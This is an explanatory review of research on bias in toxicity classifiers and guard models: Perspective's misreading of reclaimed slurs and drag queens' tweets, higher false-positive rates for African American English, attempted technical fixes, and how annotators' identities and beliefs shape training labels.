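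*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, a 2019 Google paper by Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, reported a similar failure, in which toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic but not "Some people are straight". AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported that Perspective gave "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a score of 32%, but only 3% when the speaker was "a French man". Both scores are below a threshold of 80%, so this result alone does not show that a site would have hidden either comment.

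Dixon and colleagues explain that whether such a difference is unfair to people depends on how a site uses the score. If a site deletes high-scoring comments, people will find it harder to discuss gay life there. If moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" will appear sooner, and people who did not use the word will wait longer.

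Classifiers may also misjudge people's writing when they have seen too few examples like it. In USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024), the researcher Dorn reports that tweets by non-binary people were more likely to be misclassified as toxic, and that the less represented a gender group was, the higher its tweets scored for toxicity.

### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the group it targets sometimes use among themselves with affection or pride. The training data may contain too few examples of such harmless use, and a classifier without information about the speaker also lacks part of the evidence it needs to recognize it.

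Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) tested four classifiers on reclaimed slurs in *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short test posts. They based the set on earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Many of the harmless posts, such as "We fought hard for queer rights", closely resemble hateful ones, such as "That's only natural for a queer like you". They kept only posts that at least four out of five annotators labelled as intended, so the set leaves out the uses of reclaimed slurs that people disagree about.

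The four classifiers were Perspective, SiftNinja (a commercial product), and two research models trained on different collections of tweets. Of the 81 posts with reclaimed slurs, the research models classified 39.5% and 33.3% correctly, Perspective 28.4%, and SiftNinja 18.5%.

| Classifier | Hateful posts with a slur that it flagged | Harmless posts with a reclaimed slur that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
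| First research model | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Second research model | 41.0% | 66.7% |
| Perspective | 66.0% | 71.6% |
| SiftNinja | 50.0% | 81.5% |

All four classifiers flagged the harmless posts at least as often as the hateful ones. This may be partly because the hateful posts used a wider range of slurs, some of which the classifiers did not recognise. But the result suggests that their decisions depended mostly on particular words and little on how people used them. SiftNinja caught only 9% of all the hateful posts in the set. Perspective wrongly flagged all 51 posts that contained a reclaimed form of the N-word or either of two slurs for gay men. The only harmless posts it correctly left unflagged contained "queer" or "bitch".

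Perspective did much better with swearing. It correctly passed 98% of harmless posts that contained it, such as "I wish someone could get me the f*ck out of here", probably because its training data contained many such posts. It also passed 84.1% of neutral statements about groups, but only 54% of positive ones, such as "I love immigrants", and 15.6% of posts that quoted hateful statements to denounce them. It was still the most accurate of the four classifiers overall, at 76.6%.

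Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective's "identity attack" score in December 2020, using a 50% threshold, so their results do not cover Perspective's toxicity score or later versions.

Newer classifiers still have this problem. Sabadin and colleagues ran *HateCheck* posts through three newer guard models, which are language models that check text against a written safety policy. The smallest, released in 2025, flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs. The three models flagged between 26% and 61% of all the harmless English posts that resembled hate. The comparison is somewhat unfair because developers designed the models to check requests to chatbots under a broad policy, not to find hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems.

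### Drag queens and white nationalists

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. Perspective rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

Díaz and colleagues reproduce one of the tweets, Darienne Lake's message about a fellow performer: "So proud of this bitch. Love seeing you on @AmericanIdol." Linguists call this mock impoliteness, because the context shows that no insult is meant. Dias Oliva and colleagues draw on research which found that LGBTQ people use it to cope with hostility. Friends who trade insults get practice at shrugging off the same words from people who mean them.

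The comparison with white nationalists combines two errors. Perspective gave friendly tweets high scores because they contained swear words and slurs, and it gave some racist tweets low scores because they contained none. A politely worded racist argument is still disrespectful, so it should count as toxic under Jigsaw's definition if it is likely to drive people away. The comparison also does not provide a false positive rate, because an account's high toxicity level does not show how many of its tweets a site would have removed. Like the *HateCheck* results, these scores come from a version of Perspective that Jigsaw later changed.

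Better software could not settle every such case. Díaz and colleagues point out that a drag queen may write for friends who understand the joke, but anyone on Twitter can read it, and someone new to the community may mistake it for malice. Consent between the speakers is not enough either, because two homophobes might happily exchange slurs about gay people, so Díaz and colleagues would also consider what the words do and whom they affect. That standard is sensible for a moderator who knows the people involved, but an annotator who sees one tweet can rarely apply it.

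### Jigsaw's record and the end of Perspective

Much of the evidence against Perspective comes from Jigsaw itself. Its researchers reported Perspective's failure on the sentence "I am a gay man", explained the cause and released data so that others could look for better solutions. Jigsaw then held a public competition on the problem, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare among commercial providers. Jigsaw also published some of its code and the individual annotators' ratings for the Civil Comments collection.

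Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's openness affects their account. Its failures are unusually well documented, and no comparable evidence exists for its closed competitors, so the amount of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse. They also acknowledge that they may have underrepresented cases where it worked well.

Jigsaw did not document who Perspective's annotators were or fully explain how they had labelled the comments. Outsiders could measure a disparity, such as Perspective's tendency to flag African American English, but without this information they could not tell whether it came from the choice of annotators, the annotators' instructions or the comments the annotators saw.

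Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI, "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area" and its own changing mission. It is not offering users direct help moving to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language and the annotation guidelines. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to study those scores after the closure, but unless Jigsaw releases the models, they cannot find out how Perspective would have scored a new sentence.

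## Why toxicity classifiers flag African American English

Perspective's mistakes with friendly swearing and reclaimed slurs affected some writers more than others. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English (AAE), the two sentences mean the same thing, because "his ass" can mean "him". AAE is a variety of English with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. Many African Americans use it, though not in every setting, and so do some other people.

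Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, took the second sentence from a linguist's study of supposed obscenity in AAE. They wanted to know whether people who label tweets misread AAE in the same way, and whether classifiers learn the error from their labels. Later researchers have mostly confirmed that classifiers flag AAE more often, but they disagree about how much of the gap comes from swear words.

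### Estimating dialect from words

Twitter profiles rarely state a person's race, so researchers usually infer the dialect of a tweet from its text. Sap and colleagues used a program that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor had built in 2016 from about 60 million American tweets with known locations. Blodgett's team matched the tweets to census figures for the neighbourhoods they came from, and the program learned which words were typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. It estimates how likely a new tweet is to be AAE and how likely it is to be "white-aligned" English, the variety associated with white neighbourhoods.

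Tweets with a high AAE probability tend to show the spellings and grammar that linguists describe. But the program bases its estimate on words, and one word may be enough for a high probability. In a sample of its output in Ghimire (2025), *How AI Fails*, "I did not mean to say dat" has an AAE probability of 96%, and "Smh", short for "shaking my head", has 90%. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the program's estimates and the race that Twitter users reported for themselves. A weak correlation is expected because many tweets by African Americans contain no AAE, but it means that results for "AAE tweets" are not results for African Americans in general.

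### Labels and false positives

Sap and colleagues studied two collections of tweets that many developers had used to train classifiers. Thomas Davidson and others published the first in 2017, with about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. Antigoni-Maria Founta and others published the second in 2018, with about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

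In the Davidson dataset, the correlation between a tweet's AAE probability and its label was 0.42 for "offensive" and −0.057 for "hate speech". The annotators therefore put much of the AAE in the milder category but did not treat it as especially hateful. In the Founta dataset, the correlation was 0.355 for "abusive" and 0.141 for "hateful".

The researchers then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on tweets not used in training. The table shows the false positive rates as counts. Each row gives the number of tweets in each dialect that the classifier assigned a particular label, out of every 1,000 that annotators had not given that label.

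| Training dataset | Label wrongly given | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 463 | 90 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 8 | 38 |
| Davidson | Neither | 11 | 79 |
| Founta | Abusive | 260 | 45 |
| Founta | Hateful | 17 | 8 |

The best-known figures in this field, 46.3% and 9.0% for "offensive", are the shares of tweets not labeled "offensive" that the classifier called offensive. Those tweets include ones that annotators had labeled hate speech, so the figures are not quite the shares of harmless tweets that the classifier would flag, although people often read them that way.

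This matters because the Davidson dataset contains very few harmless AAE tweets. Using a looser cut-off for dialect, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) counted 4,878 AAE tweets in the dataset in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*. Annotators had labelled about 94% of them offensive, 4% hate speech and only 2% neither. If Sap and colleagues' test tweets had similar proportions, the 46.3% figure was based mostly on AAE tweets that annotators had labelled hate speech.

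Halevy and colleagues avoided this problem by merging "offensive" and "hate speech" into one toxic category. A standard classifier still wrongly flagged 30.8% of harmless AAE tweets, compared with 10.8% of harmless tweets in standard English. However, their test set had only about 13 harmless AAE tweets, so 30.8% is about four tweets.

Sap and colleagues' results on two much larger collections are more reliable. One had 56 million tweets sorted by estimated dialect. The other had 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 survey participants who had stated their race, so it didn't require a program to estimate dialect. Neither collection had toxicity labels, so the researchers compared the average probability that each classifier assigned to its main toxic label.

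| Classifier and label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | African American authors | White authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, "offensive" | 38.7% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Founta, "abusive" | 24.6% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The classifiers rated AAE tweets about twice as likely to be offensive or abusive as white-aligned ones. The ratio was about 1.5 for tweets by African American authors compared with tweets by white authors. This second gap may be smaller because African Americans often write tweets without AAE features, or because the dialect program picks out tweets with unusually strong language.

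Perspective also tended to give AAE tweets higher toxicity scores in December 2018. The correlation between its toxicity score and AAE was 0.453 in the Founta dataset but only 0.056 in a random sample of ordinary tweets from the 56 million. A site could still remove a much larger share of AAE tweets than of other tweets, because removals depend on the small share of tweets with high scores.

### What annotators did when told the dialect

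The annotators of both datasets had seen little more than the text of each tweet. To find out whether they would have judged differently with more information, Sap and colleagues showed 1,351 tweets to new crowdworkers, with five answers for each tweet. One group saw only the tweet. A second group was told the tweet's likely dialect, and a third the likely race of its author. The workers said whether the tweet was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. These were their answers for the AAE tweets:

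| Information given | "Yes", offensive to anyone | "Maybe" | "No" | "Yes", offensive to me |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive to anyone. Only the information about race made a significant difference when workers judged whether a tweet offended them personally.

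The experiment shows that annotators can label the same words differently when they know more about them, but it does not isolate the effect of knowing the dialect. The instructions also told workers that the suffix "-ass" and a form of the N-word "are considered harmless in African American English", and gave examples with the expected answers. Some workers may have learned something about AAE, while others may simply have followed the guidance. Sap and colleagues add that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that about three quarters of the workers were white.

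The drop in "yes" answers could include two kinds of correction. A worker who thought "I saw his ass yesterday" was a remark about someone's body had misunderstood the sentence, which a short explanation can fix. A worker who understood the sentence and still found it coarse was making a value judgment about swearing. Telling that worker what AAE speakers consider harmless replaces one group's standard with another's. There are good reasons to prefer the standard of the people in the conversation, but the experiment cannot show that it is correct. Annotators' own beliefs also play a part, since *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports a small correlation between racist beliefs and rating AAE posts as racist.

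### Five datasets and two keywords

In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) audited Thomas Davidson's own dataset and four others in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained a simple classifier on each dataset, using only words and short phrases. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by people whose tweets were, on average, at least 80% "black-aligned" or 80% "white-aligned" according to the Blodgett program. They repeatedly drew random samples from the resulting 1.1 million black-aligned tweets and 14.5 million white-aligned ones.

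| Training dataset | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Only the classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy dataset gave any label significantly more often to white-aligned tweets. That label was "racism", and very few tweets of either kind received it. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled the Waseem dataset, but the classifier trained on it still flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

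Davidson and colleagues recognised that the two groups of tweets might contain different words. The form of the N-word that ends in "-a", which African Americans typically use without hostility, appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. "Bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively. They therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained one of these words.

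Most of the gaps became much smaller when the tweets being compared contained the same word. Among tweets with the N-word, the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset called 41.8% of the black-aligned ones offensive and 57.8% hate speech, compared with 34.7% and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones, so the white-aligned tweets got the harsher label more often. Counting both labels, it flagged more than 99% of the tweets in each group. It also flagged nearly all tweets with "bitch". One large gap remained in the Founta dataset, whose classifier labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets with "bitch" as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones.

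Davidson and colleagues conclude that the bias tends to persist even among tweets with the same keyword. This holds for several labels, but the near-equal totals suggest that the classifiers responded mainly to the word itself, and so flagged the N-word almost automatically, even when an African American used it in the ordinary, friendly way.

These two words still cannot explain most of the overall gap. The Davidson classifier flagged 22.2% of black-aligned tweets as offensive or hateful and 8.4% of white-aligned tweets, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. The two words together were at most 3.3 points more common in black-aligned tweets, so even though the classifier flagged nearly every tweet that contained them, they account for no more than about a quarter of the difference. The rest must come from other features of the tweets, which could include other swear words.

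### Whether the tweets are equally toxic

A higher rate of flagging is evidence of bias only if AAE tweets are not more toxic than other tweets. Sap and colleagues say in a footnote that they assumed this, and that checking it would require a deep understanding of social norms about profanity. Davidson and colleagues thought white-aligned tweets were more likely to contain racist language, since African Americans are often its targets, but they could not rule out that the two groups of tweets actually differed in how much abuse they contained.

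A real difference in rates of abuse is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Founta's team that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. Suppose the true figure for black-aligned tweets were 6%, twice the top of that range. The Founta classifier flagged 17.8% of them as abusive, so about two thirds of its flags would be false even if it caught every abusive tweet. However, the estimate depends on what counts as abuse, and a stricter annotator would arrive at a higher one.

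The way the datasets were assembled is a more serious problem. Davidson's team collected tweets that contained words from Hatebase, an online list of terms associated with hate speech. Some of these words are common in AAE, so AAE tweets make up about a fifth of the Davidson dataset, compared with 1.4% of the Founta dataset, according to Halevy and colleagues. Other listed words, such as "bird", "Charlie" and "yankees", have harmless everyday meanings, and Sap and colleagues found that a classifier associated these words with tweets that were not hate speech.

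The search may therefore explain much of the 0.42 correlation. If AAE tweets tended to enter the dataset because they contained swear words, while more of the white-aligned tweets were about baseball, annotators would label the AAE tweets offensive more often even if they had no prejudice against the dialect. This objection applies less to the Founta dataset, which began with a random sample, although its creators also added tweets with Hatebase terms and negative sentiment. In that dataset, annotators labelled 84% of the AAE tweets and 26% of the standard English tweets toxic.

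The dialect program has a similar problem. It recognises AAE by vocabulary, so if it treats the N-word or certain swear words as signs of AAE, the tweets it selects will contain more of those words than AAE speakers normally use. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. The survey of people who stated their own race is the best answer to the objection, because it found a gap, though a smaller one, without using the program.

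None of these checks replaces having AAE speakers label a random sample of tweets whose authors' race is known. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) describe the lack of such a dataset as a gap in the research.

### Swear words, spelling and grammar

Harris and colleagues looked for the features of AAE that lead to the flags. They trained BERT, a general-purpose language model, on the Davidson and Founta datasets and ran the two resulting classifiers on 50,000 tweets that had at least a 90% probability of being in AAE. The Davidson classifier labelled 28.5% of them offensive. The researchers then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass" and "people" for "bitches".

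| Label | With swear words | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (Davidson) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate speech (Davidson) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (Founta) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hate speech (Founta) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Swear words clearly affect the results, especially for the Founta hate speech label. But the Davidson classifier still labeled nearly two thirds of the cleaned-up tweets offensive, more than twice the share for AAE tweets overall. Imperfect replacement of the swear words explains part of this. When the researchers checked 50 tweets by hand, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept the same meaning. Some replacements were also mild insults, and both classifiers still flagged "Brittany dry butt".

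Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the experiment and confirmed that replacing swear words reduces the number of flags. The size of the reduction depended heavily on the replacements they chose, and they could not reconstruct the original list, so the direction of Harris and colleagues' result is more reliable than its exact size.

To test the effect of grammar, Harris and colleagues listed AAE words and phrases in four categories, including "finna" (about to), "he be" for a habit, and double negatives such as "ain't nobody". The Davidson classifier labelled between 25% and 29% of the tweets in each category offensive, about the same as for all 50,000 tweets. The researchers conclude that these features have little effect. But all the tweets were in AAE, so the result shows only that AAE tweets with these features are no more likely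 to be flagged than other AAE tweets. The researchers did not compare them with the same sentences in standard English, which they recommend for future work.

In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024), Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24. Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier, scored them at 0.03 and 0.76, and a version designed to be less biased scored them at 0.02 and 0.53. Neither sentence contains a swear word, and they differ mainly in spelling. That may be enough to raise the score if the classifier's training data included few harmless comments with such spellings.

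Resende and colleagues also searched tweets, YouTube film reviews and recorded interviews for more than 1,800 entries from a dictionary of AAE. On Twitter, the top fifth of Perspective's scores started at about 0.25 for texts with no dictionary expression and at about 0.55 for texts with at least one. The gap was smaller in speech. Excluding texts with swear words made no statistical difference to the results, which suggests that profanity is not the whole explanation.

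Their measure of AAE is questionable, though. They found about one dictionary expression per sentence both in interviews with African Americans and in interviews with white people in Ohio. Many of the expressions must therefore be common in other kinds of English, or have ordinary meanings that a word search cannot distinguish from the AAE ones.

Sap and colleagues' own check gives similar evidence. For one word at a time, they removed every tweet containing it and recalculated the correlations between AAE and the labels. Almost all the correlations remained. The exception was "hateful" in the Founta dataset, where removing tweets with the friendly form of the N-word reduced the correlation from 0.141 to 0.047. However, each test left all the other swear words in place, so the check cannot show what would happen without any of them.

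If the gap comes from profanity, saying that the classifiers apply one rule to everyone is a fair defence of a profanity filter but a weaker defence of a toxicity classifier. A site for children may reasonably want no coarse language at all, but toxicity is supposed to mean something other than swearing, and Perspective had a separate score for profanity. Perspective's good results with ordinary swearing in *HateCheck* show that a classifier can learn when a strong word is innocent. But it needs harmless examples to learn this, and 98% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson dataset are labelled toxic.

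### Attempts at a technical cure

Relabelling tweets is expensive, so several teams tried to make classifiers ignore dialect while training them on the existing labels. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) describes an early attempt. No dataset had labels for both toxicity and dialect, so the researchers took a sample of 20,000 tweets associated with African American users and treated them all as non-toxic. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), by Zhou, Sap and colleagues, reports that the method improved fairness only slightly.

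Zhou and colleagues tested two other approaches on the Founta dataset. The first trained a simple model on only the tweets' dialect probabilities, alongside a full model trained on their text. The simple model already accounted for whatever dialect could predict, so training pushed the full model less strongly to learn it. The researchers then discarded the simple model. The second approach trained a classifier on only a third of the tweets, leaving out those that were suspiciously easy to classify. An ordinary classifier wrongly flagged 16.8% of harmless AAE tweets. The first approach reduced this to 16.1%, and the best version of the second, which kept only the hardest tweets, reduced it to 13.7%.

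Even that improvement did not carry over to tweets by people who had stated their race. The ordinary classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African Americans and 7.2% of those by white people. The classifier trained on the hardest tweets flagged 11.7% and 6.4%, so the gap only narrowed from 5.4 to 5.3 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues got better results by changing the labels. They had the language model GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If annotators had labeled the original toxic but a classifier labeled the rewrite harmless, the researchers changed the original's label to harmless. They changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE labels this way. One such tweet said that somebody needed anger management and used the N-word, which GPT-3 replaced with "guy". A classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless AAE tweets, and the difference in flagging rates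 between African American and white authors fell from 5.4 percentage points to 3.7.

Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average. They warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE. GPT-3 also removed some of the swearing as it translated, so the method discounts a tweet's profanity as well as its dialect. The method also bases an AAE tweet's label on a translation into white-aligned English, which is a questionable test of whether AAE speakers would find the original offensive. Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label such tweets.

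Halevy and colleagues combined several models instead. A general classifier checks each tweet. If it finds the tweet toxic, the Blodgett program estimates the dialect, and any tweet it identifies as AAE goes to a second classifier, trained on many more AAE tweets, for the final decision. This reduced the false positive rate for AAE from 30.8% to 26.2% on the Davidson dataset and from 22.9% to 18.3% on the Founta dataset. The test sets had about 13 and 17 harmless AAE tweets, so each improvement amounts to less than one tweet.

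Halevy and colleagues also measured how often the models flagged tweets as toxic, which does not depend on the test tweets' labels. On a combined dataset of 134,457 tweets, an ordinary BERT classifier flagged AAE tweets 2.85 times as often as tweets in standard English, and the combination of models flagged them 2.78 times as often. The second classifier was trained on labels from the same annotators, so it could correct little of their bias.

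Halevy and colleagues also read all 17 of the AAE tweets on which their system disagreed with the annotators in one test. They thought the annotators were mistaken about six of them. One of these, which annotators had labelled toxic, asked what the reader knew about living in the ghetto and eating cottage cheese three times a day. A classifier that correctly labels this tweet non-toxic is counted as wrong, so a test based on biased labels can make an effective method of reducing bias appear to fail.

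### Newer measurements

The gap persists in classifiers still in use. In November 2025 Ghimire tested toxic-bert, a free and widely used classifier trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition. It gave 10,000 AAE tweets an average toxicity score of 0.279 and 10,000 tweets in standard English an average of 0.148. The average scores for "identity hate" were 0.046 and 0.005. About half of the AAE tweets had toxicity scores below 0.05, so the higher average comes largely from a minority of tweets with high scores.

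Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless and found more false positives for AAE at every threshold between the two extremes. Like the 2019 studies, this test assumes that AAE and other tweets are equally toxic and uses tweets from the Blodgett collection, so it has the same weaknesses. Toxic-bert is also an older model, and its documentation recommends Detoxify instead. But Resende and colleagues had already found higher scores for tweets with AAE expressions in both versions of Detoxify they tested.

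More recent language models also treat AAE differently, although the evidence is mostly about tasks other than moderation. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models with publicly available weights on 17,479 AAE tweets and their translations into standard English. The models gave the two versions different sentiment labels (positive, negative or neutral) in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. These figures count differences in either direction, and some of the differences may come from the translation.

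The researchers also measured how strongly the models tended to continue a text in standard English, even when it began in AAE. Using a list of grammatical features adapted from Harris and colleagues, they found that sentence structure had the greatest effect, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody". Harris and colleagues had found that grammar had almost no effect on toxicity labels. The two results are compatible because continuing a text in standard English is different from labeling AAE as offensive. But the newer result shows that AAE grammar affects language models' output when researchers compare it directly with standard English.

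*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) found a related problem in reward models, which developers use to train chatbots to give answers people prefer. The models matched human preferences about 4% less often for texts in African American English (AAE) than for texts in mainstream white English, and they often rated the AAE texts lower.

Guard models have now replaced Perspective for some uses, and these results do not show how often guard models flag harmless AAE. Sabadin and colleagues tested two current guard models in eleven languages in 2026, but they did not test AAE separately. For the effect of dialect, they cite the 2019 studies. They point out that AAE is a variety of English, the language for which developers have the most data, so a shortage of English text cannot be the only cause of that effect. A guard model trained on far more AAE than the 2019 classifiers may interpret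 it more accurately, but it could still flag harmless AAE if its training labels resemble those in the Davidson dataset.

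## Who the annotators are and what they are asked

Zhou and colleagues advise having AAE speakers label AAE tweets, on the assumption that labels depend on who assigns them. Several studies confirm that they do, although annotators' race and other group memberships predict their answers less well than one might expect. The wording of the question and the rule for merging the answers also affect the labels. A developer who chooses the annotators, the wording or the merging rule is deciding whose standards the classifier will learn.

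### Annotators' beliefs

In the first of two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes*, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts. Five posts contained swear words, five were in African American English (AAE), and five expressed prejudice against Black people, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". The participants also filled in questionnaires about their attitudes, including one that measured what the researchers call racist beliefs, meaning denial of racial inequality and resentment of racial minorities.

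People who scored high on racist beliefs gave the prejudiced posts much lower ratings for racism. The correlation was −0.574, so these beliefs account for about a third (0.574 squared) of the variation in ratings between participants. People who believed more strongly that hate speech is harmful gave higher racism ratings, with a correlation of 0.528. Participants' race mattered much less, with Black participants rating the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59. Their racism ratings did not differ significantly.

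For the AAE posts, the correlation between racist beliefs and racism ratings was 0.089, so those beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts. In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Race again made no difference to the ratings of AAE posts, but conservatives rated them as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Hiring more Black annotators may therefore do little by itself to reduce the number of AAE tweets labeled toxic. These results do not quite test Zhou and colleagues' proposal, though, because not all Black Americans speak AAE, and some AAE speakers are not Black.

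The researchers also compared the ratings with Perspective's toxicity scores. For the prejudiced posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. This suggests that Perspective tended to underrate the same posts as people with racist beliefs. But the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they call this part of their work a pilot study.

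Developers have a good reason not to let people who deny racial inequality decide which posts are racist, because their denial affects the very thing they are judging. The case for excluding people with traditional values from rating swearing is weaker. They found posts with swear words more offensive (a correlation of 0.252), but they were accurately reporting what offends them. The researchers recommend that dataset creators measure annotators' attitudes and publish them with the labels, which would at least let later users know whose opinions the labels reflect.

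### In-group and out-group annotators

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared annotators who belonged to the group a post was about with annotators who did not. They recruited 828 Americans to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups. The posts came from a collection of machine-written statements about minorities, and for most of them a language model also wrote one comment to precede the statement and one to follow it. Three annotators from the group and three from outside it rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the group, and the researchers counted scores above 3 as toxic.

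The in-group and out-group labels differed for 27.5% of the posts. Some of these differences would have arisen even between two panels from the same group, because each panel had only three people and the annotators' overall agreement was only moderate. But the differences also had a pattern, with out-group annotators more often seeing harm where in-group annotators saw none, particularly in posts about women, Black people, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, out-group annotators more often missed harm that in-group annotators saw. Errors in the two directions were more balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. A developer therefore could not correct out-group labels just by making them all more lenient.

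Annotators were asked how toxic a post would be to the group, which is a good reason to prefer in-group labels here. In-group annotators could draw on their own experience, while the others had to guess how the group's members would react. That experience is not enough to decide whether a site should remove a post, because removal also affects the author and other readers.

Suvarna and colleagues then trained the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on three versions of the labels. They tested it on 669 other posts and treated the in-group labels as correct.

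| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Majority of all annotators | 74.9% |
| In-group | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training on posts of this kind, since even the out-group labels raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. Using in-group labels instead added another 2.9 points, or about 19 more posts classified correctly, but the test favoured them because it used in-group labels as the standard. Compared with training on the majority label from all annotators, training on in-group labels gained only about two posts. The choice of labels therefore made a fairly small difference to the classifier, at least when half of the annotators came from the group.

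Existing classifiers did worse. Perspective's accuracy was 58.6%. Only about 40% of the posts in the dataset were toxic, so labeling every post harmless would have given an accuracy of about 60%.

### When members of a group disagree

Preferring in-group labels is simple only if group members mostly agree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do when labelling reclaimed slurs. Six Black annotators labelled 100 posts containing the N-word, six LGBTQIA+ annotators labelled 100 containing a slur for gay men, and nine women labelled 100 containing "bitch". They answered seven questions about each post, including whether the use was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation program to report it as hate speech. They answered the reporting question twice, first supposing that the post's author belonged to the group and then supposing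 the opposite.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For a yes-or-no question, Dₒ is how often two annotators gave different answers to the same post, and Dₑ is how often they would differ if all the answers were shuffled at random. If half of all the answers are "yes", two shuffled answers would differ about 50% of the time. If the real answers differ 40% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 0.2. Complete agreement gives an alpha of 1, and researchers usually consider 0.8 high.

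| Slur | Average over all questions | Is the use derogatory? | Report it if the author is in the group? | Report it if the author is not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur for gay men | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| N-word | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| "Bitch" | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

These figures are very low, but annotators can agree most of the time and still have an alpha near zero. If 90% of the answers to a question were "yes", two answers picked at random would differ only 18% of the time. Annotators who also disagreed 18% of the time would have an alpha of zero, despite agreeing in 82% of cases. There could therefore be a broad consensus that outsiders should not use the N-word, even with an alpha of −0.06.

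The study is also small. Its six annotators form 15 pairs, and each belongs to 5 of them, so one person with unusual views can affect a third of the comparisons. Chance and colleagues recruited the annotators through organisations for Black people, queer people and women who work in AI, gave them no training, and do not claim that the results hold for these communities in general.

Some of the disagreement came from missing information. Two annotators interpreted a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because only one of them took it as a reference to Beyoncé. Other posts used a slur for gay men in its British sense, a cigarette. But the interviews also revealed differences in values. One trans annotator did not feel entitled to reclaim the slur because they thought it belonged more to gay men than to trans people. Chance and colleagues argue that disagreement of this kind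 is a real feature of how communities use such words, not an error. Their argument is convincing in the trans annotator's case, but a little more context could have resolved the disagreement about the lemonade tweet.

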